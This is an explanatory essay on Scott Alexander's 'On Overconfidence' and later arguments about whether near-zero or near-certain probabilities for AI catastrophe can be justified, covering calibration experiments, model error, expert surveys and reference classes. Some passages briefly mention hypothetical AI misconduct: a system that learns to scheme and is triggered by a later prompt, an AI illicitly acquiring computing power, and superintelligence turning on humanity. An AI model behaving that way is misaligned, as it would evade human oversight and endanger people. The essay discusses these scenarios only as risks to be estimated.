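# Scott Alexander's "On Overconfidence" and near-zero probabilities for AI catastrophe

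## What the essay argued and whom it answered

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "On Overconfidence" on Slate Star Codex in August 2015. The essay answered people who put the chance of dangerous artificial intelligence at one in a million or less. Alexander argued that almost nobody can know enough about the next hundred years of technology to justify a number that small, and that most people who offer one do not realise how much certainty they are claiming. He did not argue that the risk is high, and a reader could accept the whole essay and still put the chance of disaster at 1% or 0.5%.

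By 2015 a small number of researchers and donors had begun to treat advanced AI as a possible cause of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They worried mainly about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. People arguing about this risk conflate three probabilities: that advanced AI arrives by some date, that it leads to catastrophe, and that a given effort, such as one more researcher's career, averts the catastrophe. Each is smaller than the one before, often much smaller, so a sensible estimate for one can be absurd for another.

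### The calculator

An interactive online calculator prompted the essay. It came from the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of doing the most good. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* (2015) introduced the calculator as a way to estimate the chance that joining the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe. Users entered the size of the risk, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert, and the community's likely size by the time risky systems arrived. The calculator's makers expected the result to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. They also suggested a rough bar, based on the fact that fewer than ten billion people share whatever influence the present has over the future. By that bar, a career with much less than a one in ten billion chance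 of averting catastrophe is probably not the best use of a person's share.

For the size of the risk, users chose from a menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Readers objected that the lowest option was far too high. One commenter, whom Alexander quoted, could hardly believe it, and put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". On Facebook and Tumblr others made the same complaint. (A week earlier Alexander had criticised the journalist Dylan Matthews over a vastly smaller figure, 10^-67, for the chance of affecting AI risk at all.)

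Alexander described the menu as a question about whether dangerous superintelligence would exist within a century. A user who commented on the makers' announcement quoted different wording, under which users were to estimate "the total existential risk associated with developing highly capable AI systems", after allowing for all future safety work. So the makers wanted the chance of catastrophe, but the angry commenter had given the chance that human-level AI arrives at all. One in a million is a much bolder estimate for arrival, since a person can expect powerful AI without expecting it to do great harm.

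### What one in a million commits a person to

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy. For example, if they announce a 90% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, it should rain on about ninety of them. Expressed as odds, 90% is 9 to 1 in favor, and one in a million is 999,999 to 1 against. Here, a "near-zero probability" means an estimate of one in a million or less for AI catastrophe or for the AI that could cause it. "Extreme confidence" means a credence of at least 99.9% or at most 0.1%.

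Alexander began with experiments in which people who gave themselves a one in a million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time. He then turned such claims of confidence into a bet. You win $1 each time you declare yourself sure to one part in a million and are right, and lose $1 million each time you are wrong. Someone whose error rate really is one in a million would almost break even, losing an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per declaration (0.999999 × $1 minus 0.000001 × $1,000,000). Someone with an error rate of one in a thousand would lose an average of about $999. Alexander doubted that the many people who would take this bet on tomorrow's sunrise would also take it on the course of AI over the next century.

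Alexander argued that anyone who gives superintelligent AI this century a one in a million chance should believe they could make a million similar predictions and be wrong at most once. He imagined writing them all down, with entries such as no superintelligent AI this century, no simple geoengineering fix for global warming, and no proof that P = NP. At 25 predictions a page, they would fill about 27 volumes the length of *War and Peace*, at 1,500 pages each.

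Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, had used the same test earlier in *Infinite Certainty*. He equated a credence of 99.9999% with making a million "equally fraught" statements and being wrong about once on average, which would take roughly a year of talking at one statement every twenty seconds, sixteen hours a day. "On average" makes this more accurate than Alexander's wording, because if errors are independent, even a perfectly calibrated person will make two or more in about a quarter of such sets of a million statements. Alexander's slip does not help his opponents much, because the error rates in the experiments were tens of thousands of times too high.

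How much the test can prove depends on which statements a person treats as comparable. Someone who thinks human-level AI is as remote as a perpetual-motion machine will choose predictions about perpetual-motion machines for comparison and feel safe. In *Infinite Certainty* Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make ten thousand separate statements as certain as "53 is a prime number" and be wrong only once. A reply titled *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* checks the example by noting that the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56, so 7 does not divide 53, and the number is prime. That seems a fair answer for arithmetic, where a doubter can repeat the steps, but nobody can check a prediction about the year 2115 that way. The test helps people notice how strong their claim is, but showing that the claim is wrong requires evidence about predictions of this sort.

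As evidence, Alexander listed experts who had called a technology impossible or far off. Ernest Rutherford, a Nobel laureate and leading authority on the atom, dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard saw how to produce it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The astronomer Lalande assured the French Academy that a hot-air balloon was impossible, and the Montgolfier brothers launched one within a year. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned this pattern into a rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist declares something impossible, the scientist is very probably wrong.

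Alexander chose three famous expert denials because they turned out to be wrong, and he didn't count the ones that turned out to be right, so his examples can't establish an error rate. They are still some evidence against a probability of one in a million, because at that error rate we would expect three such failures only if experts of this standing had made something like three million comparable denials. The examples are hardly any evidence against an estimate of 2%.

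Yudkowsky deliberately left the calibration experiments out of *Infinite Certainty* because he had seen people use them to discount their opponents' confidence and forget them when considering their own. Alexander put them at the start of his essay. His argument does at least apply to both sides, since someone who is 99.9999% sure that AI will destroy humanity faces the same 27-volume test as someone equally sure that it won't.

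### The appeal to experts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of researchers, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Alexander, citing a 2014 version, used the answers of one group, the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. According to the essay, they gave human-level AI more than a 70% chance of arriving within a century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Alexander multiplied the three figures and got about 4% (3.5% before rounding).

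The multiplication should not include the 50%. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, then asked what its long-run effect on humanity would be. The respondents' estimate of catastrophe therefore already applies whether or not superintelligence follows. The correct product is 70% × 10%, or 7%.

The published figures for that group differ slightly from Alexander's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2070, and the mean probability of existential catastrophe was 8%. Multiplying the two gives just over 7%. The mean probability of catastrophe across all four groups was 18%. None of these products is strictly a forecast for this century, because the question about impact had no deadline.

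The sample is small, since only 29 of the hundred replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades and a keynote speaker at a conference whose participants were also on the mailing list, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed a random selection of those who had not answered and got two more replies from the most-cited authors. Both expected human-level AI sooner than the rest of that group did, but two replies are too few to support a conclusion. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, and did not present the results as well-founded predictions.

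However, Alexander's argument needed the survey to be only very roughly accurate. An estimate of one in a million implies that the experts' 7% is too high by a factor of 70,000, and a skewed sample would not normally produce an error that large. Only two of the 170 respondents across all four groups answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 10% chance of existing. Alexander put the gap at a factor of 40,000 for people who gave catastrophe a near-zero probability, and at 300,000 for the commenter, who had given one in a million for human-level AI itself. Dividing the experts' figure by one in a million yields the 40,000, but the same method would yield 700,000 for the commenter.

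Later surveys have not produced estimates nearly that low. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported on a poll of 2,778 AI researchers by the think tank AI Impacts, in which the average estimate for human extinction from AI was 5%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because "catastrophic" in the MIT study is a lower bar than existential catastrophe.

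### When the model may be wrong

Some people have more than a feeling behind their one in a million. They have an argument, perhaps with a calculation in it, and the calculation gives a tiny number. The number then holds only if the argument does. Writing X for the event and reading the upright bar as "given that", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

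Model error is the chance that the reasoning behind a probability is itself mistaken, the last factor in the formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the formula to low-probability disasters, with the safety reports for particle colliders as their test case. Their worked example starts from a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and suppose that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. Then:

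- model right: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion
- model wrong: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Ord and colleagues thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of error was generous even for a careful paper. They cited an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, used about thirty steps to put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. An error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give the whole chain a 0.3% chance of failure, far larger than the risk it was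 meant to bound. The collider's safety case did contain a gap. It relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence, although observers would see a surviving planet however dangerous the universe was. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed, and their corrected calculation still found the risk tiny.

Ord and colleagues accepted in general that a flawed argument might have overstated the risk, but they denied that this answers their point when the stated probability is already close to zero, because nearly any other value is higher. They also considered the possibility that their own method was mistaken. Even with a 90% chance of that, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

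Alexander had made the same point without the formula in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs more often than once in a billion times, so your confidence that the incumbent will win should be well below the model's figure. The post also gives a rule of thumb that if you are only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can reduce your probability by a factor of at most about a hundred, whatever number the argument produces.

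In the 2015 essay, Alexander put the point more strongly. He argued that a one in a million estimate implies no more than a one in a million chance of having the wrong model, missing something or miscalculating. The formula requires only that the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by the chance of X if it is, stay below one in a million. If human-level AI would still have only a 1% chance once your argument against it had failed, you could allow the argument a one in ten thousand chance of failing. That standard is easier to meet but still demanding for an argument about a century of research. Most of the remaining dispute is over the chance of X if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues found to be the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate.

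Alexander illustrates the difficulty with examples of things a sceptic might have missed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that such people would invent AI within the century. The probability of AI by that route is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total for all routes cannot be lower than that, so the sceptic's one in a million is at least a hundred times too small. In another example, the hard part of building a mind is over once one has a rat's brain, and the rest is mostly scaling up. A 10% chance that this is true and a 10% chance of at least rat-level AI this century give a probability of 1%. Alexander made these inputs up, and a sceptic may reject them, but even 0.1% for each step of the genetic route gives one in a million, which leaves nothing for the rat-brain route or for routes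 that nobody has thought of.

Alexander also gave an example of overconfidence from finance. The year before the 2007 financial crisis, he reported, some investment bankers gave their trading strategy a one in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. He likewise rejected the suggestion that AI risk is not worth discussing because it is a matter of "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' name for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. A bank loses the same money whether or not anyone could have put a probability on the loss, and not knowing which model to use is one more reason to avoid extreme probabilities.

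Alexander did allow very small probabilities in some cases, such as lotteries and hypotheses that nothing singles out from countless rivals.

### Two equals who are both certain

The last part of the essay moves beyond AI. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's credences cannot go on disagreeing. Real people constantly do, so Alexander proposed a weaker version, jokingly called Aumann's Less-Than-Total-Disagreement Theorem, which says that two rational people should not both end up 99.9% sure of opposite answers. Suppose you and an equally intelligent and well-informed friend are each that sure of opposite answers, comparing evidence changes neither of your minds, and no body of experts backs either of you. At least one of you must be wrong, so people in that position are, on average, right at most half the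 time, though each claims to be wrong only once in a thousand times.

*Epistemic modesty* (2017) presents a more demanding form of the idea. If someone in exactly your epistemic position gives 20% to a claim you hold at 80%, you are as likely to be wrong as they are, and if there is no time to resolve the disagreement, you should both move to 50%. Alexander asked for much less. The two friends can keep disagreeing, even at 90% and 10%, as long as neither comes within a fraction of a percent of certainty.

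In a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers, some 80 were at least 99.9% certain that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in the galaxy, and some 170 were at least 99.9% certain that they do not. One group must be wrong, so at least 80 of these 250 people were mistaken. That is an error rate of at least 32%, though each had claimed at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Alexander drew the political lesson that people who gave a heretic even a 5% chance of being right would hardly burn anyone at the stake.

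On AI, the argument has force only for people who accept their opponents as equals. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe near zero can reply that people who worry about it don't understand the technology. The commenter could not easily say that of the field's most-cited researchers, so the survey matters more to Alexander's case than its quality would suggest.

### Alexander's own estimates

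At the end of the essay Alexander asked readers for six probabilities and gave answers in ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that nobody would see them before making their own. Decoded, they are:

| Claim | Alexander's credence in 2015 |
|---|---|
| There is a god | 5% |
| Psychic powers exist | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human-caused warming raises temperatures by at least 1°C by 2050 | 90% |
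| A pandemic kills at least a billion people within five years, by 2100 | 15% |
| Humans land on Mars by 2050 | 80% |
| Superintelligent AI exists by 2115 | 25% |

Of the probabilities Alexander lists, only the one for psychic powers reaches extreme confidence, and it is exactly at the threshold. His 25% is the probability that superintelligence will arrive, meaning AI better than almost every human at almost every cognitive task. The list includes no probability for catastrophe. Although Alexander scolded the commenter for defying the experts, his 25% is somewhat lower than the 35% implied by their answers as he reported them (70% for human-level AI, multiplied by 50% for superintelligence after it).

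In a note at the top of the essay, Alexander admits he is "not actually that sure" of its thesis, and adds that this presumably makes him extra sure of it.

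## When a very small probability can be justified

Alexander accepted that people can often say "one in a million" and be right. His plainest example was the lottery. If a hundred million people hold tickets and exactly one will win, you can predict for each holder separately that they will lose. A million of these predictions would fill the 27 volumes, with only a 1% chance of even one mistake. He compared this to throwing darts. If a target is half red and half blue, only a superb player can be almost certain of hitting red, but if all but a millionth of it is red, anybody can.

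Sometimes a very small probability is the only consistent choice, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who refused on principle to go as low as 0.1% would break this rule in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, since they would have to give every ticket more than a 0.1% chance. Alexander's argument therefore can't be that extreme confidence is always wrong, and a sceptic about AI can ask why catastrophe shouldn't get a probability as low as a lottery ticket's.

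### Does anything single out AI catastrophe?

In Alexander's example, a Christian says that Jesus either is God or isn't, so the chance is 50-50. An atheist answers that this claim is only a tiny part of the possibilities, which include Allah, Vishnu and gods nobody has heard of. Yudkowsky calls the Christian's mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means giving one claim serious weight when nothing singles it out from countless rivals. Hell is a harder case, since either it exists or it doesn't. Alexander argued that Hell needs a mechanism for judging souls, another for moving them and a third for punishing them. Few possible universes include all three, so Hell is also a small part of the possibilities.

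He warned that this kind of counting is easy to get wrong. By his figure, about 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency in 2015, but Hillary Clinton's chance of winning was far higher than one in 150 million because polls showed she was a leading candidate.

The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar argument about AI, writing that existential risk is a distant possibility, just like every other future one might imagine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replied by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. You could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, and killing everyone might be only one of them. That would not make the danger 1%, and adding another hundred harmless motives would not halve it. Counting the ways to arrange the Earth's atoms would instead make doom seem nearly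 certain, because most arrangements contain no living people. Both results depend on how the person counting divides up the possibilities.

The people who worry about AI offer specific reasons. A reader commenting on *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay defending tiny estimates, named three routes to disaster: training gives a powerful system a goal that is incompatible with human life, somebody builds a destructive system on purpose, or a system learns to scheme and a later prompt triggers it. The reader wondered whether they had good reasons for their own small probability for each route, or only disliked writing zero. These scenarios may be wrong, but they are specific to AI, as the polls were specific to Clinton. A sceptic who wants to stay at one in a million has to answer them and be almost certain that the answers are right.

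### Strong evidence from ordinary sources

Perhaps near-certainty is easier to reach than Alexander suggests. Mark Xu's *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of Xu telling a stranger his name. Beforehand, the odds that a given person is named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Afterwards, the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on Xu's driving licence. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two spoken words therefore had a likelihood ratio of 20 million to 1, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Moving from even odds to a million to one against takes only about 20 bits, so a sceptic might hope to justify a probability that low from everyday knowledge of computers and companies.

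Marcello Herreshoff, replying to Xu, thought that evidence of this strength usually makes an improbable claim worth considering, and much more rarely makes a plausible claim nearly certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence, studying a licence cannot make you more than 99.9% sure of its holder's identity, because a thief's would look exactly the same. In Xu's own example, the odds reach 20 to 1, or about 95%. Another reader, Satvik Beri, added that people become overconfident when they combine small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them.

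Herreshoff's limit matters a great deal for AI because, in many catastrophe scenarios, life stays mostly normal until near the end. Another ordinary year is therefore only slight evidence against those scenarios. To justify a probability of one in a million, a sceptic needs evidence that would look different if catastrophe were coming.

Xu also suggests that you may be less overconfident than the average person. By Xu's figures, 12% of people are not overconfident, and an hour or so of calibration training might be enough to show that you are much less overconfident than average. That could justify more trust in your 90% or 99% estimates, but an hour of questions can't show whether you are wrong once in a thousand times or once in a million.

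### Large systems and long chains

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes the intuition that any complicated situation must leave at least a 1% or 5% chance of disaster. Probabilities in large systems are often close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay's less trivial example is the Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A large random network almost certainly has no such path when links are sparse and almost certainly has one once they pass a certain density, with only a narrow range in between.

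"On Overconfidence" also gives a historical reason to expect diminishing returns from AI long before superintelligence. Past scientific and industrial revolutions went through a burst of innovation, spread into industry and then slowed down. If AI follows the same pattern, the chance of superintelligence is tiny, and so is the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't determine which side of the threshold AI is on. If you are 99% sure that a network is too sparse to have a Hamiltonian path, your credence that it has one is about 1%, however sharp the threshold. A handful of past revolutions can make someone fairly confident that progress will stall, but the sample is far too small to support odds of a million to one.

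The coin example also assumes that the coins are fair and independent. If there is even one chance in a thousand that the coins are double-headed, the probability of 20 heads rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The steps towards an AI catastrophe could easily share a cause too. If researchers misunderstand how training shapes a system's goals, their safety methods might fail, and so might the tests meant to catch those failures.

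According to the essay, the AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that thinking about a system is small-scale and can go wrong, however large the system is. As an example, Nanda said he was a firm atheist but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation as low as 10^-20. This is the model-error argument again. The essay answers that historical patterns and mathematical models are evidence, so a critic needs contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method to overturn them. It adds that Nanda's objection is better suited to metaphysical questions like Pascal's wager on the existence of God, where evidence is hard to collect, than to questions about machine learning.

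The first answer is too demanding, because a critic who had allowed for an unknown flaw in the collider safety case would have been right even without being able to name it. The second is stronger, since evidence about machine learning does accumulate, and a good model of the field deserves more trust than a guess about theology. But the essay offers only an analogy with earlier booms, not a tested model.

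### Extrapolating from past deaths

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports his low estimates with calculations. He puts the risk of human extinction from any cause in the next year at about 10^-8, or one in a hundred million. At a constant rate, that comes to one in a million over a century. He notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in a million per year. He thinks humans are much hardier than a typical mammal species.

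Grilo's most detailed work is on war. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* takes estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000 and adjusts them for missing records. The researcher who compiled the data supplied the adjustments and called them little better than a wild guess. In the worst year, conflicts killed about 1% of humanity, so Grilo had to extrapolate from there to 100%.

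Grilo first had software fit 111 types of statistical distribution to the worst tenth of years. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was zero, and the 95th percentile was 5%. He rejected the 5% figure because it would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving the six centuries. He put more weight on Pareto distributions, in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. A Pareto curve fitted to the 32 deadliest years gives an annual extinction risk of about 9 × 10^-12, while one fitted to roughly the deadliest half of the years gives about one in 8,000. The number of years included therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than ten million. Grilo prefers the deadliest years because extinction is an extreme event and larger death tolls become rarer more quickly among them. He says it would take "extraordinary evidence" to justify assigning an AI conflict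 a decent chance of causing extinction.

All of this assumes that a new cause of death will follow the pattern of the old ones. Grilo defends the assumption by pointing out that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000. On the forum, he tested it against another person's numbers, which implied a 6% chance of extinction from AI within ten years. Grilo estimated that for war deaths, a toll ten times as large is about 2.5% as likely (10^-1.6). If AI followed that rule, a 6% chance of killing everyone would imply a 239% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity (0.06 ÷ 10^-1.6), which is impossible. The other person replied that the rule doesn't fit, because a superintelligent AI would most likely kill everybody or nobody. Wars kill small numbers of people far more often than large ones, but an agent that wanted to remove humanity would have little reason to stop at a tenth.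 Records of past wars can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI would be like.

Grilo also compared extinction by war to a person growing as tall as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which we can safely rule out. A critic answered that we rule it out because of what we know about bones, food and oxygen, and that a curve fitted to people's heights would be a poor substitute for that knowledge. If men average 172 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, a height of 242 cm is almost impossible under a normal curve, yet several people born since 1980 have exceeded it. Grilo replied, fairly, that he fits his curves to the extremes and so would not have made that mistake. The critic's broader point still holds. We can safely dismiss the astronomical height for several separate physical reasons, and nobody has comparable reasons to dismiss an AI catastrophe.

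Even Grilo's calculation for AI gave a probability above one in a million. He fitted a power law to predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus about smaller AI disasters and got a 0.004% (one in 25,000) chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100. He thinks power laws tend to overstate such risks.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. Different ways of combining them put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The main classes give these averages for a fifty-year period:

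| Reference class | Average chance of extinction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a much cleverer one appears | 6.7% | Species may die out for reasons unlike anything AI would do |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the starting assumption drives the result |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | It stretches small incidents into eight billion deaths |
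| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | AI may pursue goals, which an asteroid does not |

These averages give some cases more weight based on intuition, and Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough. Even so, the lowest average is about 54 in a million.

It is hard to justify a probability of one in a million from a record of harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption for an event that has never happened, under which the risk from the next invention after n harmless ones is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). After 81 harmless inventions, the risk is 0.61%. A risk of one in a million would require about half a million threatening inventions that had all turned out harmless.

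Alexander doubts that base rates can settle the matter. He writes that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, but that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis". The 2015 essay warns against a simpler case of such reasoning, that Clinton's chance must be below 1 in 50 because no woman had won any of 50 presidential elections. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it rules out using base rates, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise at least shows which comparison an estimate depends on. Thinking of AI as another asteroid gives a low number and thinking of it as a more intelligent species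 gives a high one, so someone unsure which comparison is better should end up somewhere in between, well above one in a million.

### Refusing to give a number

Some critics reject all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, theory or personal judgment. They say no past case resembles extinction by AI. Theory can help with asteroids, whose physics we understand, but they say we have no such theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond. They describe personal judgment as guessing.

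We also can't use a good track record to decide whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is identical but never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take something like a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore go a whole career without anybody noticing.

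Nobody can check a 1% estimate, which is a real problem for people who give one, but this doesn't support one in a million, because nobody can check that number either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and object only to governments relying on these estimates. They remark that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%, or 150 in a million.

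A 2026 essay on LessWrong gives a more mathematical reason for distrust. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence comes in. Asteroid risk qualifies, since each new observation of an orbit affects the estimated chance of impact. With AI, a framework that predicts doom and one that predicts safety may fit everything seen so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is then about 1, so updating by Bayes' rule leaves everyone's probabilities unchanged. Some evidence may even move their estimates further apart. One commenter objected that ordinary knowledge of algorithms and economics bears heavily on the question, much as Xu would expect. The essayist replied that even a large amount of evidence is useless if both sides predicted it. The proposed remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system illicitly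 acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on what each sign would mean.

If the essay is right, a confident estimate of one in a million depends on a person's starting framework as much as a confident 90% does. Alexander made a similar complaint about "Knightian uncertainty" in 2015, and he later named the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. If the alien starship appeared, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they had no base rate for it.

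Alexander goes further than he needs to when he says that a person who knew nothing about a claim should give it 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks this rule, and it does have a problem. Three rival answers to a question you don't understand can't each have a 50% chance. But his estimate for AI barely depends on the rule. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) points out that we do have some knowledge, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that this alone should give a low starting probability. Alexander then raises it because AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, and arrives at a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100. He uses a number because "very unlikely" could describe both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, and a percentage distinguishes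 them.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an essay in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper, proposes abandoning such numbers and acting on whichever idea best survives criticism. Anyone who follows this advice must give up the claim that the risk is one in a million, as well as everyone else's estimates.

### The same charge against near-certain doom

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog accused them of overconfidence, arguing that the future is hard to predict and that the case for doom has several disputed steps, so nobody should be nearly certain of all of them.

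Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. Failing that, there is a 70% chance that researchers solve the problem in time, then a 60% chance that a near miss persuades people to shut the technology down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway. Doom requires every safeguard to fail:

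0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The resulting 2.6% covers only AI that turns on people of its own accord. The blogger put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control in some other way at about 8%. Even someone who gave each safeguard a 90% chance of failing would get only 59%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. People forget to estimate each probability as if all the earlier safeguards had already failed, they count the same reassuring evidence at several stages, and they leave out other routes to the same end. If ordinary training has failed, for example, more of the same training is a poor reason for hope at the next stage. Harms showed that the method can also make a catastrophe look likely. Assuming a modest-sounding 99% chance that humanity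 survives AI in each of the next hundred years gives a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

Harms said that Yudkowsky and Soares had become so pessimistic after years of failing to find solutions, and that nobody should become extremely confident from reading one short book. He also thought that Bentham's Bulldog was the one taking an extreme position. Neither charge is as serious as the one Alexander made against the commenter in 2015. A person who is 99% sure of doom expects about 10,000 errors in the 27 volumes, and a person who puts doom at 2.6% expects about 26,000. Allowing for model error moves both estimates towards the middle, and it has a much larger effect on an estimate of one in a million.

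Yudkowsky's record gives some grounds for suspicion. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the reviewer notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and places that forecast in a long line of failed prophecies from Malthus to the Y2K bug. But the reviewer adds that a person can be overconfident and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

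## What tests of extreme confidence have found

Alexander claims that people who see a one in a million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. This fits experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether homicide or suicide kills more people. They then gave the odds that they were right, from 1 to 1 (a pure guess) up to a million to 1 or more.

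Three of the experiments used this odds scale: Experiment 2 with 66 people, Experiment 3 with 40 and Experiment 4 with 42. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, quotes most of the results for the group of 66:

| Stated odds of being right | Wrong answers if calibrated | Wrong answers in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
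| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% | 10% |

People were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. Above that, their odds grew much faster than their accuracy. They gave odds of more than 100 to 1 for almost a quarter of their answers. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong 4% of the time in Experiment 3 and 6% of the time in Experiment 4.

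Alexander's three error rates on Slate Star Codex match no single experiment. His 20% for people who are 99% sure fits Experiment 4, and his 15% for a one in 100,000 chance of error fits Experiment 2. His 5% for one in a million falls between two of the three results, 4% and 6%. Experiment 2 alone would have given him 27%, 15% and 10%, so his mix of figures makes people look slightly better calibrated than that group was. This hardly affects his argument, because even a 4% error rate is 40,000 times too high for people who claim a one in a million chance of error.

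A few deceptive questions can account for many of the errors on a test like this. In the group of 66 people, 30% gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, which is false. Newspapers cover murders heavily, so many people were misled in the same way. That makes the mistake more understandable, but a person who says "a million to one" is also claiming to be almost certain that the question is not deceptive.

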